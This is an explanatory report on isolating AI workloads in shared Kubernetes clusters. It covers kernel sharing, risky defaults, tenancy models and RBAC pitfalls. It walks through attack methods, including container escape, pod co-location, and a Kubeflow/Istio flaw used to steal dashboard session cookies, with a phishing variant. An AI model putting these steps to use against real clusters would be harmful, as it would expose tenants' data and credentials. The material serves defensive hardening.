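# Isolating AI Workloads in Shared Kubernetes Clusters

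## What workloads share in a Kubernetes cluster

Kubernetes is open-source software for running programs across a group of machines, called a cluster. Google released it in 2014, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body, now hosts the project. Users describe what they want to run, and Kubernetes finds machines with room, starts the programs there and restarts them when they fail. The programs come in containers, packages that hold an application and the libraries it needs. *Kubernetes v1.37* (Sharma, Tineo et al., 2026), the project's announcement of its current release, describes Kubernetes as becoming the de facto standard for running AI and machine-learning work at scale.

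Organisations share clusters mostly to save money. *Breaking Multi-Tenancy in Kubernetes Over and Over* (Lehawany and Nobis, 2026), a white paper from the security firm ERNW, says that sharing uses hardware better and takes less administration than giving everyone a separate cluster. The saving is larger with GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation, because idle ones are expensive. Those who share a cluster are called tenants. They can be people, teams, customers or automated agents, and their workloads should not be able to read or disturb those of other tenants.

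Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy* page describes a cluster as a control plane and a set of worker nodes. The control plane consists of the API server, its database and the controllers that determine what runs. Each node is a physical or virtual machine that runs tenants' programs.

### From a text file to a running process

Suppose a researcher wants to train an existing model further on the company's documents, using one GPU. The researcher writes a short text file describing a pod, which is the smallest unit Kubernetes runs. A pod consists of one or more containers that share a network address. The file specifies the container image and requests for memory, processor time, a GPU and a storage volume. The researcher then uses a command-line tool to send the file to the API server.

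The API server checks who sent the file and whether that person may create pods. It then applies admission control, a set of checks that can accept, change or reject the object, and writes the accepted object to a database called etcd. Even before the pod runs, it shares this server and database with every other tenant's objects, including Secrets, which hold passwords and keys.

A fault at this level can spread from one tenant to another without an attacker. The newsletter Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending November 29, 2026* (2026) describes a bug in Services, which provide stable addresses for changing sets of pods. If a write to etcd timed out but went through later, Kubernetes could give two Services the same address.

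A controller is a program that compares the objects users have asked for, as recorded in the database, with what exists and makes up the difference. It usually has permission to do so anywhere in the cluster, which makes it a useful target for attackers. In September 2026, the Kubernetes project fixed CVE-2026-2270, a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, which are groups of pods with fixed identities. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) explains that a user with permission to write certain objects in one part of the cluster could get the controller to create a pod in another part, where the user had no right to create one directly.

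Next the scheduler picks a node with enough free memory, processor time and GPUs. It ignores who owns the pods already there unless someone has written rules requiring it to check. By default it also places pods one at a time, so a training job that needs many pods may get only half of them placed and hold those GPUs while it waits for the rest. Sharma and colleagues describe gang scheduling, which places all of a job's pods or none and reached beta in v1.37.

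On the chosen node, an agent called the kubelet picks up the assignment. It calls the container runtime, the software that creates containers, to download the image to the node's disk. A network plugin gives the pod its address. The kubelet attaches the storage volume, and the runtime starts the training script. These node components normally run as root, the Linux user with full control of the machine. Kubernetes v1.37 also promoted to beta an option to run all of them as an ordinary user (Kubernetes, 2026).

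A running pod shares the node's kernel, the core of the operating system, with every other pod on that node. It also shares the runtime, the network plugin and the local disk, and its storage volume probably comes from a system that serves other teams too. Even if the pod has a GPU to itself while it runs, it shares the GPU's driver, which is code inside the node's kernel that every container using a GPU on that node calls. Google Cloud, which sells a managed version of Kubernetes, therefore lists the host kernel, reached through the driver, as the main point of attack even where each pod has its own accelerator.

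### A container is a process

A container is one or more ordinary processes running on the node's own operating system, not a small virtual machine. An administrator who logs in to the node and lists its processes will see the training script alongside the kubelet and the other tenants' programs.

Four features of the Linux kernel make the script behave as though it had the machine to itself:

- Linux namespaces limit what a process can see. One kind gives it a private list of processes, another a private file tree, and another its own network interfaces. Kubernetes' *Services, Load Balancing, and Networking* notes that all the containers in a pod share one network namespace, which is why they can talk to each other as if they were on a single machine.
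- Control groups, or cgroups, limit how much a process can use. The kernel counts the memory and processor time of each group and slows or kills processes that exceed their limit. Cgroups do not divide everything: processor caches, for instance, stay common to the node.
- Capabilities split the powers of root into about forty pieces. A program can be root inside its container and still lack the piece that would let it load new code into the kernel.
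- Seccomp filters system calls, the requests through which a program gets the kernel to open a file or send data. A pod that names no filter runs without one unless the node's administrator has set a default. Of the three policy levels in Kubernetes' *Security* documentation, only the strictest forbids leaving the filter out.

The same kernel enforces all four limits. A virtual machine, by contrast, boots its own kernel and has access only to virtual hardware. An attacker inside a container needs one exploitable bug in a system call that the filter permits. If that bug gives control of the node's kernel, the attacker can also bypass the other three limits, because the kernel enforces them. Sometimes no bug is necessary, because a pod can ask to run as privileged, which turns off most of these protections, and some kernel settings affect every container on the node when one container changes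 them.

Kubernetes uses the word "namespace" in an unrelated sense, to mean a named group of API objects, such as all the pods and Secrets of one team. AWS's *Tenant Isolation* guide calls it a logical partition and lists what administrators can attach to it, including quotas, network policies and service accounts. The name is stored in the cluster's database, and the node's kernel does not use it. Two pods on one node therefore share just as much of the kernel in different Kubernetes namespaces as in the same one.

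Lehawany and Nobis recall that the Kubernetes project first designed namespaces to keep names and objects in order, and only later added the access controls that let people use them for security. Many things are still outside namespaces. Google Cloud's list of what tenants share includes the controllers, the add-ons and the definitions of any new object types installed in the cluster.

### The defaults in the current release

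The current Kubernetes release, v1.37, came out on 26 August 2026, and v1.38 is scheduled for 16 December. Four defaults documented for earlier versions matter for isolation, and none of the v1.37 changes that Sharma and colleagues describe reverses them.

Pods can reach one another over the network, even across nodes and Kubernetes namespaces. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, all traffic to and from the pods in a namespace is allowed until someone creates a policy there. If the cluster's network plugin doesn't enforce policies, the API still lists the policy, but it has no effect.

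By default, every pod also receives a credential. Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* explains that a pod that names no account gets the default one for its namespace, and the kubelet places that account's token in the container as a file. Kubernetes' *Configure Service Accounts for Pods* gives the path, `/var/run/secrets/kubernetes.io/serviceaccount/token`, and the setting that prevents this, `automountServiceAccountToken: false`. Without added permissions, the default token is close to harmless because its account can do little more than discover which kinds of object the API offers. The token has also been short-lived since v1.22, so a stolen copy expires. The risk grows when someone grants the account more permissions to get an application working, because every pod that uses the account then has them. Pod certificates, a second kind of identity, became stable in version 1.37, but a workload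 has to opt in to them and they do not remove the token.

The remaining two defaults concern the kernel. An ordinary container runtime starts processes on the node's kernel. A sandboxed runtime puts a separate kernel between the workload and the node's kernel, but a new cluster has none configured. An administrator must install one and create a RuntimeClass, the setting that selects it. A pod then runs in the sandbox only if it specifies that RuntimeClass by name or admission control adds the name. Other pods stay on the ordinary runtime, so a cluster can run almost no workloads in a sandbox even after one is installed.

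In a managed service, the cloud provider may already have chosen the network plugin, and it may have changed other settings. Anyone assessing a particular cluster can start from the Kubernetes defaults but has to check how that cluster is configured.

### The AI workloads that end up together

Organisations that build or use AI models tend to run several quite different programs on the same machines. The table lists the common ones. A "checkpoint" is a copy of a model saved partway through training, and "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model.

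| Workload | What it holds | Untrusted input it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Training job | Training data, checkpoints, credentials for storage | Outside datasets, downloaded models and software packages |
| Model server | Finished weights, users' prompts and the answers | Requests from anyone who can reach it |
| Notebook | Its user's data and credentials, often an API token with real permissions | Code that the user writes, copies or installs |
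| Data-processing worker | Raw data, credentials for the stores it reads and writes | Documents, images and archives from outside |
| Sandbox for model-written code | Files for the task, sometimes a key for an outside service | The code itself, and whatever text led the model to write it |

A training job can be unsafe even if it serves no outside users, because it loads files that other people made, and some common formats for saved models can run code when a program opens them. The job also tends to hold an organization's most expensive assets and spread them over many nodes at once.

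Model servers, by contrast, may be meant to take requests from strangers. CNCF observes that popular serving programs such as vLLM and Ollama come with an unencrypted web server, so anyone on the path between user and server can read the traffic, including API keys. It adds that a stolen key for an AI service can cost its owner thousands of dollars in usage. Unencrypted traffic and stolen keys are old problems in network security, but a single pod may be worth more when it runs an AI workload.

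A notebook is a web page in which a data scientist types code and runs it piece by piece on the cluster. Notebooks are meant to run arbitrary code, so this ability can't be patched like a flaw. Kubeflow, an open-source machine-learning platform, gives each user profile its own Kubernetes namespace and creates a service account there for notebooks and pipelines. Lehawany and Nobis opened a notebook in a standard installation of Kubeflow 1.9.1 and listed what its token allowed. The notebook could create and change network-routing objects, some of which affected a gateway that all users shared. The user had done nothing to get these permissions, which go well beyond those of the near-harmless default token.

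Kubeflow is also an example of what they call unobvious multi-tenancy. It lets many people run their own code, even when the cluster appears to have only one tenant because it has a single, trusted operator and no outside users of its API.

The newest workloads in shared clusters are sandboxes where AI agents run programs they have written or open web pages. Kubernetes (2026) describes these workloads as using a lot of memory, running untrusted code and then sitting idle until the next prompt. In its tests with code builds, automated browsers and Python environments, moving the idle memory to fast disks allowed up to three times as many pods on a node. The higher density saves resources but also puts more untrusted programs on each kernel. If a sandbox runs beside a model server, most of the risk falls on the server because it holds the model weights.

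### Three ways for isolation to fail

Leakage occurs when data from one workload reaches another through something they share. Linux protects against this in ordinary memory by filling each page with zeros before giving it to a new process. Google Cloud warns that standard GPUs and its own TPU accelerators do not automatically clear their memory between pods. If one team's training job finishes and another team's pod starts on the same GPU, the new pod might be able to read parts of the first team's model. Google Cloud requires rebooting the virtual machine between mutually untrusted workloads.

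A container escape happens when code in a container gains access to the node or to other containers on it. Suppose a data-processing worker opens a malicious image file that exploits a bug in the image library. The attacker can now run code, but only inside the container. A second bug, in the kernel, then gives the attacker root access to the node. Zero-filling memory no longer helps, because root can read every container's memory while it is in use, along with the service account tokens that the kubelet put on the node.

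Lateral movement is when an attacker moves from one compromised workload to other workloads, nodes or clusters. An attacker who has taken over a notebook could scan the cluster's network, find another team's model server that requires no password, and send it requests. The attacker doesn't need a container escape or a kernel bug, because the default network already connects the two pods.

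## Deciding which workloads may share a cluster, a node or a GPU

Whether two workloads can safely share a machine depends on how much harm each could do to the other. The risk is often greater in one direction. Workloads that share a resource have asymmetric trust when compromising one would harm the other far more than the reverse.

Suppose one company runs four workloads. A model server answers customers' requests, using unpublished weights that the company trained. A fine-tuning job adapts an openly available model to one customer's data. A parser unpacks and converts the datasets that customers upload. A sandbox runs code that a model wrote for an AI agent.

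The table assumes the worst placement, with all four workloads on one node. In each row, an attacker takes over the workload named at the left and then gains root access to the node. The cells list what each of the other workloads loses.

| Compromised first | Model server loses | Fine-tuning job loses | Parser loses | Sandbox loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model server | – | Customer data, checkpoints, storage credentials | Uploaded files, storage credentials | Task files, perhaps one key |
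| Fine-tuning job | Weights, prompts, answers | – | Uploaded files, storage credentials | Task files, perhaps one key |
| Parser | Weights, prompts, answers | Customer data, checkpoints, storage credentials, and trust in its training data, which the parser prepares | – | Task files, perhaps one key |
| Sandbox | Weights, prompts, answers | Customer data, checkpoints, storage credentials | Uploaded files, storage credentials | – |

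The top right and bottom left corners differ because trust between the two workloads isn't symmetric. An attacker who compromises the sandbox gets the server's weights, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. If the server is compromised instead, the sandbox loses only some temporary files and a key that the company can cancel in minutes.

The workloads also differ in how easily an attacker can take them over. The sandbox runs arbitrary programs by design, so its operator should assume that some of them are hostile. The risk that workload A imposes on workload B is roughly *p* × *c* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that an attacker takes over A in a year, *c* is the chance that the attacker crosses whatever separates A from B, and *L* is B's loss if that happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *p* is 50% for the sandbox and 2% for the server, *c* is 1% in both directions, the server's weights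 are worth $50 million, and the sandbox's contents are worth $10,000. The sandbox imposes an expected loss of $250,000 a year on the server, and the server imposes $2 a year on the sandbox. Better isolation lowers *c*, which reduces both losses without changing the ratio between them.

The sandbox's owner would therefore gain almost nothing by paying for separation, so whoever runs the cluster should make the decision. Lehawany and Nobis point to a similar imbalance in systems that build and release software. A pipeline that deploys to production may hold powerful credentials, while another on the same cluster starts automatically whenever someone, possibly a stranger, proposes a code change.

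Even in a large cluster, an attacker can improve the odds that the sandbox and the server land on the same node. *Repttack* (2021) describes an attacker who guesses the target's placement preferences and copies them, while requesting so little memory and processor time that the target's node always has room. The attacker then uses Kubernetes' anti-affinity rules, which keep chosen pods apart, to spread the attack pods over as many machines as possible. *Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) tested attacks on serverless platforms, where the provider picks a machine for each short-lived function. With relatively few functions of their own, attackers shared about half of the machines hosting the victim's functions under most schedulers. That figure doesn't carry over directly to a Kubernetes cluster with long-running pods, but pods that request a scarce type of GPU have even fewer nodes to land on,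 which makes sharing one more likely. Keeping the sandbox and the server apart therefore requires a written placement rule.

### Trust boundaries and hidden tenants

A trust boundary is a line between parties with different levels of trust, where every interaction needs a security check. Lehawany and Nobis draw three of them in a cluster that gives each tenant a Kubernetes namespace:

- **Tenant and cluster.** Tenants come from outside, so the cluster has to control what they can reach, both through the API and through their running workloads.
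- **Tenant and control plane.** Tenants send objects to the API server, which must check them strictly, because a mistake here can give one tenant power over the whole cluster.
- **Namespace and namespace.** Workloads in different namespaces can still affect one another through the network or through shared resources. In the example, the sandbox could send requests straight to the model server.

No boundary on this list separates two pods in the same namespace. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to use separate namespaces for different levels of trust. The company therefore needs at least four namespaces for its four workloads, even if a single team owns them all. The Kubernetes documentation describes giving each workload its own namespace as common practice, even when one tenant runs several.

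To decide which workloads may share resources, an administrator needs a list of tenants. Kubernetes has no object that represents a tenant, so the administrator can easily leave out people who use the cluster through a platform such as Kubeflow. Lehawany and Nobis treat a platform's user as a tenant if the user can run code in a container, make the container send network requests, read its files, or reach the Kubernetes API, even indirectly.

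By that test the company has many tenants. Any customer who can instruct the agent can get it to run code in the sandbox. A customer who uploads a dataset full of web links may be able to make the parser fetch addresses inside the cluster. If one parser pod handles two customers' uploads, those customers share a process, and no namespace or node boundary separates them. Lehawany and Nobis conclude that platforms like this may have to isolate individual workloads, because different customers' workloads can run in the same namespace.

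### Four ways to divide the machines

Soft multi-tenancy means sharing among tenants who broadly trust one another, and hard multi-tenancy means sharing designed to withstand a hostile tenant. People use the labels loosely. AWS, for instance, uses "soft" for a service even though it assumes the tenants are running untrusted code and recommends strict network policies and sandboxes for it. Knowing what each arrangement leaves shared is more informative than knowing its label.

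| Each tenant gets | Tenants still share | Main cost | Attacker it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Kubernetes namespace | API server, cluster-wide objects, nodes and their kernels, network | Careful configuration | A careless or curious colleague |
| A virtual control plane | Nodes and their kernels, network, the underlying cluster | An API server and database per tenant | A tenant who abuses the API but cannot escape a container |
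| Dedicated nodes | API server, network, storage systems | Idle capacity in each group of nodes | One who can escape a container but get no further than the node |
| A dedicated cluster | Often the cloud account and physical machines | Separate upkeep and idle capacity | A hostile tenant |

Namespaces add almost no computing overhead and let tenants easily offer services to one another. WWT's *Kubernetes Multi-Tenancy* (2026), a guide from a company that builds such systems for businesses, recommends namespaces for trusted internal teams and advises against them for untrusted outsiders. Lehawany and Nobis acknowledge that thorough hardening improves namespace isolation, though it typically remains weaker than that of separate control planes or machines.

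A virtual control plane is an API server, with its own controllers and database, that usually runs as pods on a shared cluster. Its tenant can have administrator rights and install extensions without affecting anyone else's API. This helps a team developing its own controllers. It does not isolate tenants at the kernel level, because their pods still run on the shared nodes.

With dedicated nodes, tenants run on separate kernels but still share the Kubernetes API. According to the Kubernetes documentation, this only slightly lowers the risk of disclosure. An attacker who escapes a container finds only one tenant's data on the node, but may be able to use the kubelet's permissions to move to other nodes. The model server benefits more than this, because its weights are in memory only on its own nodes and an attacker elsewhere needs a further step to reach them. Dedicated nodes also cause fewer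 compatibility and performance problems than sandboxed runtimes, and make it easier to bill tenants. An operator can combine them with namespaces or virtual control planes.

AWS considers a cluster the only Kubernetes construct that provides a strong security boundary. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* says that tenants must not share a cluster that gives them access to its API, although the virtual machines that run several clusters' control planes can often share physical hosts. Andrew Martin, who runs the security firm ControlPlane, argues in KubeFM's *Kubernetes Security for Regulated AI Workloads* (2026) that the cloud account is the most important layer, because an organisation can tear down everything in one and rebuild it after a breach. He adds that no layer is enough by itself.

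Separate clusters can also become connected again. Lehawany and Nobis warn about running one service mesh, a set of network proxies that manages traffic between services, across several clusters. Sharing credentials between clusters has the same effect. An attacker who takes over one cluster may then be able to affect the others, so the operator pays for separate clusters but gets only part of the isolation.

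### What sharing saves

GPUs are the largest capital expense in an AI data centre. CNCF's *Building an AI factory on Kubernetes* (2026) argues that whether they pay off depends on how much of their capacity does useful work. Kubernetes traditionally assigns whole GPUs, so a pod that uses a tenth of one still holds all of it. Giving every team its own cluster or block of GPUs wastes more capacity. CNCF describes operators who turn away customers they can't isolate cleanly.

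If two teams each need eight GPUs at their busiest and three on average, buying separately takes sixteen GPUs, of which six (38%) are busy on average. If their busy periods never coincide, about eleven GPUs might serve both, and average use rises to 55%. This saving comes from lending GPUs back and forth over time, so the teams never have to be on the same node at the same time. An operator can move whole nodes from one team to the other, wiping the disks and rebooting in between. Only workloads too small to fill a GPU need to share one simultaneously to save money.

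Fees for extra clusters matter less. WWT puts the usual price of a managed control plane at about $0.10 an hour, or roughly $73 a month, and at about $0.60 an hour with extended support. At the standard price, a hundred clusters would cost about $7,300 a month in fees, which is little for an organisation that owns hundreds of GPUs.

The work of running many clusters is a stronger argument for sharing. Every cluster needs its own upgrades, policies, monitoring and backups, and WWT warns that large fleets can drift into inconsistent security settings. Separation can make security worse, because a team that patches one cluster in a day may take weeks to patch forty, and the last few stay open to a published attack until they are patched.

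But a flaw in a shared control plane exposes everyone who uses it, as the StatefulSet bug of September 2026 did. Providers can also lose business by sharing clusters between tenants. CNCF notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis, in its ClusterMAX rating of GPU clouds, favors providers that give each tenant a separate cluster and marks down those that put many tenants on one.

### Where the four workloads go

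Two workloads may share a resource only if the company could bear the worse of the two losses in the pair's cells if the boundary around that resource failed. This rule puts the example's workloads in two clusters. One has the GPUs and runs the model server and the fine-tuning job on separate nodes. The other runs the parser and the sandbox, also on separate nodes.

The sandbox is the easiest workload to place. The company could not accept the loss of its weights, so the sandbox should run in a separate cluster, where it shares neither a node nor an API server with the model server. The sandbox needs no GPU in this example, so the second cluster leaves only CPUs idle. This separation costs the least and removes the largest risk. The sandbox still needs a sandboxed runtime inside that cluster to protect agents' tasks from one another. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security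 on GKE* likewise recommends sandboxes for agents that run generated code or use unverified tools.

The parser goes in the second cluster because it opens strangers' files, and it too needs a sandboxed runtime. The parser holds customers' uploads and credentials, so it should not share nodes with the agent sandbox. Each upload should get a fresh pod, with a credential that can only read that upload and write one result. The two workloads still share an API server. A company with very sensitive uploads might not accept that and would then need a third cluster.

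The fine-tuning job reads the parser's results from storage, so the clusters need no direct network connection. A compromised parser can still put false examples into the training data wherever it runs, so the job has to check the results as though they came directly from the customer.

The model server and the fine-tuning job run code that the company has reviewed, and they are the two workloads that need GPUs, so they save the most by sharing a cluster. They should have separate namespaces and separate nodes, because a malicious software package in the fine-tuning job could otherwise steal the company's model weights. The company can move nodes between the two groups as demand changes. If the job fine-tunes the proprietary model itself, it holds a second copy of the weights, and its nodes need the same protection as the server's. Google Cloud advises strict limits on who can open a shell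 on nodes that hold sensitive weights, since someone with that access can bypass even memory encryption.

Each of the two should also get whole GPUs. CNCF describes this as the cautious default between untrusted tenants, because experts disagree about whether hardware partitions of a single GPU can protect against a hostile tenant. Two small fine-tuning jobs for the same customer could reasonably share a GPU.

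A company with only one cluster can come fairly close to this arrangement with four groups of nodes and a sandboxed runtime for the parser and the sandbox. An attacker could still reach the weights through the API server or the network. According to Martin, in a large cluster that mixes sensitive and ordinary data, an attacker who breaks out of an ordinary workload and reaches the kernel can probably move from there to another node.

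Some common arrangements instead sort workloads by environment or by customer. WWT recommends separate clusters for production and testing, with namespaces inside each. The server and the sandbox would then share a cluster because both are in production. CNCF reports that operators often give large or highly trusted customers their own clusters and put smaller ones on shared machines with virtual control planes. That protects the customers with the most to lose, but a small customer with valuable data may share a kernel with one who runs hostile code.

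### Isambard-AI at Bristol

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing runs Isambard-AI, a UK national supercomputer for AI research. Most of its work goes through Slurm, a scheduler for large batch jobs. Watson, Kawafi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services*, describe adding Kubernetes for work that Slurm suits less well. They first reserved a group of nodes so that Slurm would place no ordinary jobs there, then installed Kubernetes on them.

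FRIDGE lets an outside institution use Isambard-AI's processors for medical and other sensitive research while keeping control of its data and of who may use it. The design gives each tenancy an access cluster, which receives requests and stores approved container images, and an isolated cluster, which does the computing and has no direct public connection. The clusters are separate because the institution must be able to restrict and audit every route by which data could leave. The design also means that the institution and Isambard-AI's operator do not need a data-sharing agreement.

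Within the Kubernetes installation, network policies stop pods in one tenancy from reaching those in another. They have little effect on Isambard-AI's fast interconnect, because its traffic bypasses the node's kernel. Watson and colleagues therefore give each workload a numbered domain on that network, and the switches deliver packets only within a domain. When they changed the number on one side of a connection, communication stopped. A third container given another workload's number and service identifier still couldn't join, because the permission is tied to the original container's Linux network namespace.

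The other use is hosting large models for researchers, particularly users from the UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. A group of users shares one running copy of a model, which saves GPUs and makes experiments easier to reproduce. The sandbox keeps the model's execution separate from other work. In the trial, Watson and colleagues ran Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B across two nodes with four GPUs each.

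Kubernetes caused little slowdown in tests by Watson and colleagues. A small message took about 3.11 microseconds between containers, against 2.22 without Kubernetes, and isolating the fast network added no measurable delay. Large transfers reached the same peak rate with and without it. The isolated model server produced about three times as many tokens per second as the centre's usual setup, but the team attributes this to optimisations it made by accident, so the result is weak evidence of how isolation affects speed. The hardware imposes a firmer limit, because each isolated pod takes one of only three slots that a network card offers to users, which restricts how many such pods can share a node.

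The weak point of the FRIDGE installation is that it runs jobs that use the fast network in a Kubernetes namespace that permits privileged pods. The installation does this because the jobs need software libraries from the node's own disk. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that this creates a broad attack surface and undermines the cluster's isolation model. Someone who could submit their own pod to that namespace could request control of the node. Researchers normally submit jobs through FRIDGE's interface, using prepared templates, so the node's safety depends on nobody being able to bypass that interface.

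## Separating tenants in the Kubernetes API

The API server enforces limits on who may submit pods, such as the one FRIDGE depends on. For each request, it checks the sender's permissions and then applies admission control. A Kubernetes namespace separates tenants only if an administrator writes permissions and admission rules that enforce the separation.

### Roles, admission policy and quotas

Most clusters manage permissions with role-based access control (RBAC). A role is a list of rules, each naming some object types and the verbs allowed on them, such as `get`, `create` or `delete`. A binding gives the role to a user, a group or a service account. *Breaking the Bulkhead* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) explains that a Role and RoleBinding apply within one namespace, while a ClusterRole and ClusterRoleBinding apply across all of them. RBAC rules can only add permissions, so to know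 what a tenant can do, an administrator has to find every binding that covers the tenant, including those for large groups.

Suppose the company from the previous section gives its fine-tuning team a namespace and a Role with this rule:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["*"]
  resources: ["*"]
  verbs: ["*"]
```

Although the Role applies to a single namespace, its wildcards let the team delete its own quota and network policies. They also cover the namespace object, whose labels can set how strictly Kubernetes checks new pods against the Pod Security Standards, covered later. A team member could change the labels to relax these checks, start a privileged pod, take over the node and read other tenants' data there. If an administrator later installs an extension that adds object types, the team automatically gets full control of those objects in its namespace.

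A better Role lists what the team needs:

```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: ["batch"]
  resources: ["jobs"]
  verbs: ["create", "get", "list", "watch", "delete"]
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list", "watch"]
```

The team can now start training jobs, follow them and read their logs. It can't read Secrets through the API, but a job can still mount any Secret in the namespace and run under any service account there. The namespace should therefore hold only Secrets and service accounts that the whole team may use.

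The corrected Role would still permit a job that requests a privileged container, because RBAC checks an object's type and not its contents. Admission policy has to check the contents. It can reject, for example, pods that are privileged, request another tenant's nodes, or omit the sandboxed runtime. Kubernetes has a built-in policy language, and many clusters add a policy engine such as Kyverno or OPA Gatekeeper. Lehawany and Nobis recommend starting with Kyverno's ready-made policies and writing custom ones for anything those don't cover.

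Admission control does not inspect reads, so it can't stop a tenant from reading Secrets if the tenant's role allows it. A separate policy engine can also fail. When the API server can't reach it, the server rejects new objects or accepts them unchecked, depending on a setting that the administrator should choose deliberately.

Quotas limit the total processor time, memory, storage and GPUs that a namespace can request, and the number of objects it can contain. A quota of eight GPUs stops the fine-tuning team from taking GPUs that the model server needs. Quotas can also restrict which scheduling priorities a tenant uses. Without this limit, a tenant may be able to give its pods a high priority and cause the scheduler to evict another tenant's pods.

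A tenant can stay within its quota and still delay other tenants' requests by sending too many of its own. *A Multi-Tenant Framework for Cloud Container Services* (Zheng, Zhuang and Guo, 2021) gives the example of a tenant that repeatedly asks the API server to list all its pods. Kubernetes has since added fair queuing to the API server to reduce this problem. But extensions can have their own bottlenecks, which Lehawany and Nobis suggest monitoring because quotas may not cover them.

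### Permissions that undo the separation

A few permissions let a tenant out of its namespace or give it more power than its role seems to allow.

| Permission | What a tenant could do with it |
|---|---|
| Create pods, with no admission policy | Start a privileged pod and control the node |
| Read Secrets | Collect passwords and keys; permission to `list` them reveals their contents too |
| Use the verbs `bind`, `escalate` or `impersonate` | Gain permissions that nobody granted, or act as another user |
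| Change the namespace's labels | Weaken the checks on its own pods |
| Create persistent volumes | Mount part of a node's own disk |
| Configure admission webhooks | Receive copies of objects that other tenants submit |
| Write Endpoints or EndpointSlices | Point a shared load balancer at another tenant's pods |

Nodes, persistent volumes, webhook configurations and the definitions of new object types belong to the whole cluster rather than to a namespace. Tenants should rarely have write access to any of these. Read access to cluster-wide objects can also reveal information about other tenants. Zheng and colleagues point out that a tenant who can list namespaces sees all of them, and the names may identify other customers.

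Endpoints and EndpointSlices record the network addresses behind a Service. Because they belong to a namespace, the permission to write them is easy to overlook. Kubernetes' *Reconciling the Past* (2026) explains that the project will not fix this flaw, CVE-2021-25740, because many networking tools depend on writing addresses by hand. In clusters created with v1.22 or later, the default `edit` and `admin` roles do not include the permission. The roles in a cluster upgraded from an older version may still include it, and an administrator has to remove it. Some CVE records had wrongly listed a fixed version, so vulnerability scanners could miss an exposed cluster. The project scheduled the correction for 1 June 2026.

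### How a Kubeflow notebook could take over other users' accounts

The `kubeflow-edit` role let the notebook token that Lehawany and Nobis examined in Kubeflow 1.9.1 create VirtualServices in its own namespace, a permission that belongs with those in the table. VirtualServices are objects that hold routing rules for Istio, a widely used service mesh whose gateway all profiles share. A notebook could use them to change routing on that shared gateway, which is in another namespace.

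Insinuator's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026), a post on ERNW's blog, lists the prerequisites. The cluster had to run Kubeflow from the project's official installation files, known as manifests, or from an affected distribution. The attacker also needed one of the following:

- the Contributor role in any one Kubeflow namespace
- the `kubeflow-edit` role, or the token of a notebook's service account, in any one namespace
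- a login, if Kubeflow automatically created profiles for new users

Lehawany and Nobis used the permission to divert requests for the dashboard's icon to a pod they controlled. Whenever someone opened the dashboard, their browser requested the icon and sent their session cookie with the request. By default, Istio rejected requests to the attacker's namespace from people who weren't members of it. But the namespace's owner could add members, and Kubeflow accepted a pattern that matched every address at a company's email domain. An attacker who was only a contributor would first have to steal the owner's session. With a stolen cookie, Lehawany and Nobis could use Kubeflow as the victim and control that user's data and resources.

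The boundary between namespaces failed. The API server correctly checked that the notebook was allowed to create a VirtualService in its own namespace, but the gateway then applied the object to everyone's traffic. The attacker never had to escape a container, so dedicated nodes and sandboxed runtimes would not have stopped the attack.

Lehawany and Nobis demonstrated the attack on the official manifests. They judged that most other distributions were likely to be affected too, because the roles in those distributions included the same permission.

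| Status | Distribution and Kubeflow version |
|---|---|
| Tested and affected | Official manifests 1.9.1 |
| Likely affected | Official manifests (master branch); AWS 1.7; Microsoft Azure 1.7; Google Cloud 1.8; IBM Cloud 1.8; Nutanix 1.8; QBO 1.8; deployKF 1.8; Red Hat Open Data Hub 1.9; VMware 1.6 |
| Affected only by the phishing variant | Canonical's Charmed Kubeflow 1.8 |

According to Insinuator, the flaw dates back to at least September 2019. ERNW reported it on 7 March 2025, and Kubeflow removed the permission from the role the next day. The flaw did not receive a CVE identifier until 19 May 2026, after ERNW requested one. In the fourteen months between the report and the CVE, a scanner that matched software against published CVEs would have missed the flaw.

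The published records differ on which release first contained the fix. Insinuator describes versions before 1.10 as vulnerable. OSV's *CVE-2026-47237* (2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, gives 26.03-rc.1 as the fixed version, but the last affected releases it lists are the release candidates for 1.10.0. The final 1.10.0 therefore probably has the fix. To be certain, an administrator can check whether `kubeflow-edit` still allows changes to Istio's objects. This check is also more reliable than the version number for other distributions, which may have kept an old copy of the role.

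The fix does not stop a phishing variant of the attack. Kubeflow serves notebooks from the same web address as its dashboard and API, so a browser treats them all as one site. An attacker can build a notebook that serves a malicious page, give the victim access and persuade them to open the link. The page can then record the victim's cookie or send commands to Kubeflow as the victim. Lehawany and Nobis explain why two remedies would not be enough. If Kubeflow banned custom notebook images, an attacker could adapt a standard one. If the gateway removed the cookie before passing on the request, a script on the page could still call the API through the victim's browser.

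When the white paper was published on 5 August 2026, Kubeflow was working on a fix and the variant had no CVE number. ERNW promised to update the paper once the fix was released, but no fix appears to have been released by early December. OSV's *CVE-2026-54745* (2026) describes a separate flaw that could expose cloud credentials and internal services. Version 2.17.0 of Kubeflow Pipelines fixes that flaw but does not prevent the phishing attack. Until Kubeflow separates notebooks from the dashboard, groups that distrust one another should have separate installations at separate web addresses.

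### Controllers that act across namespaces

Kubeflow could remove the permission because notebooks did not need it. Other extensions are harder to fix because they are designed to reach across namespaces.

Istio also routes traffic between services inside the cluster, usually through a small proxy beside each pod. Lehawany and Nobis showed that a tenant who can create VirtualServices can claim any hostname, and that proxies in every namespace then follow the tenant's routing rule. If a parser sends documents to a model server by name, the attacker can pose as that server and collect them. Encryption with certificates on both sides does not protect the parser, because its proxy accepts the attacker's service as the intended destination. It does help protect the real model server, because requests the attacker passes on carry the attacker's identity and the server's access policy may reject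 them.

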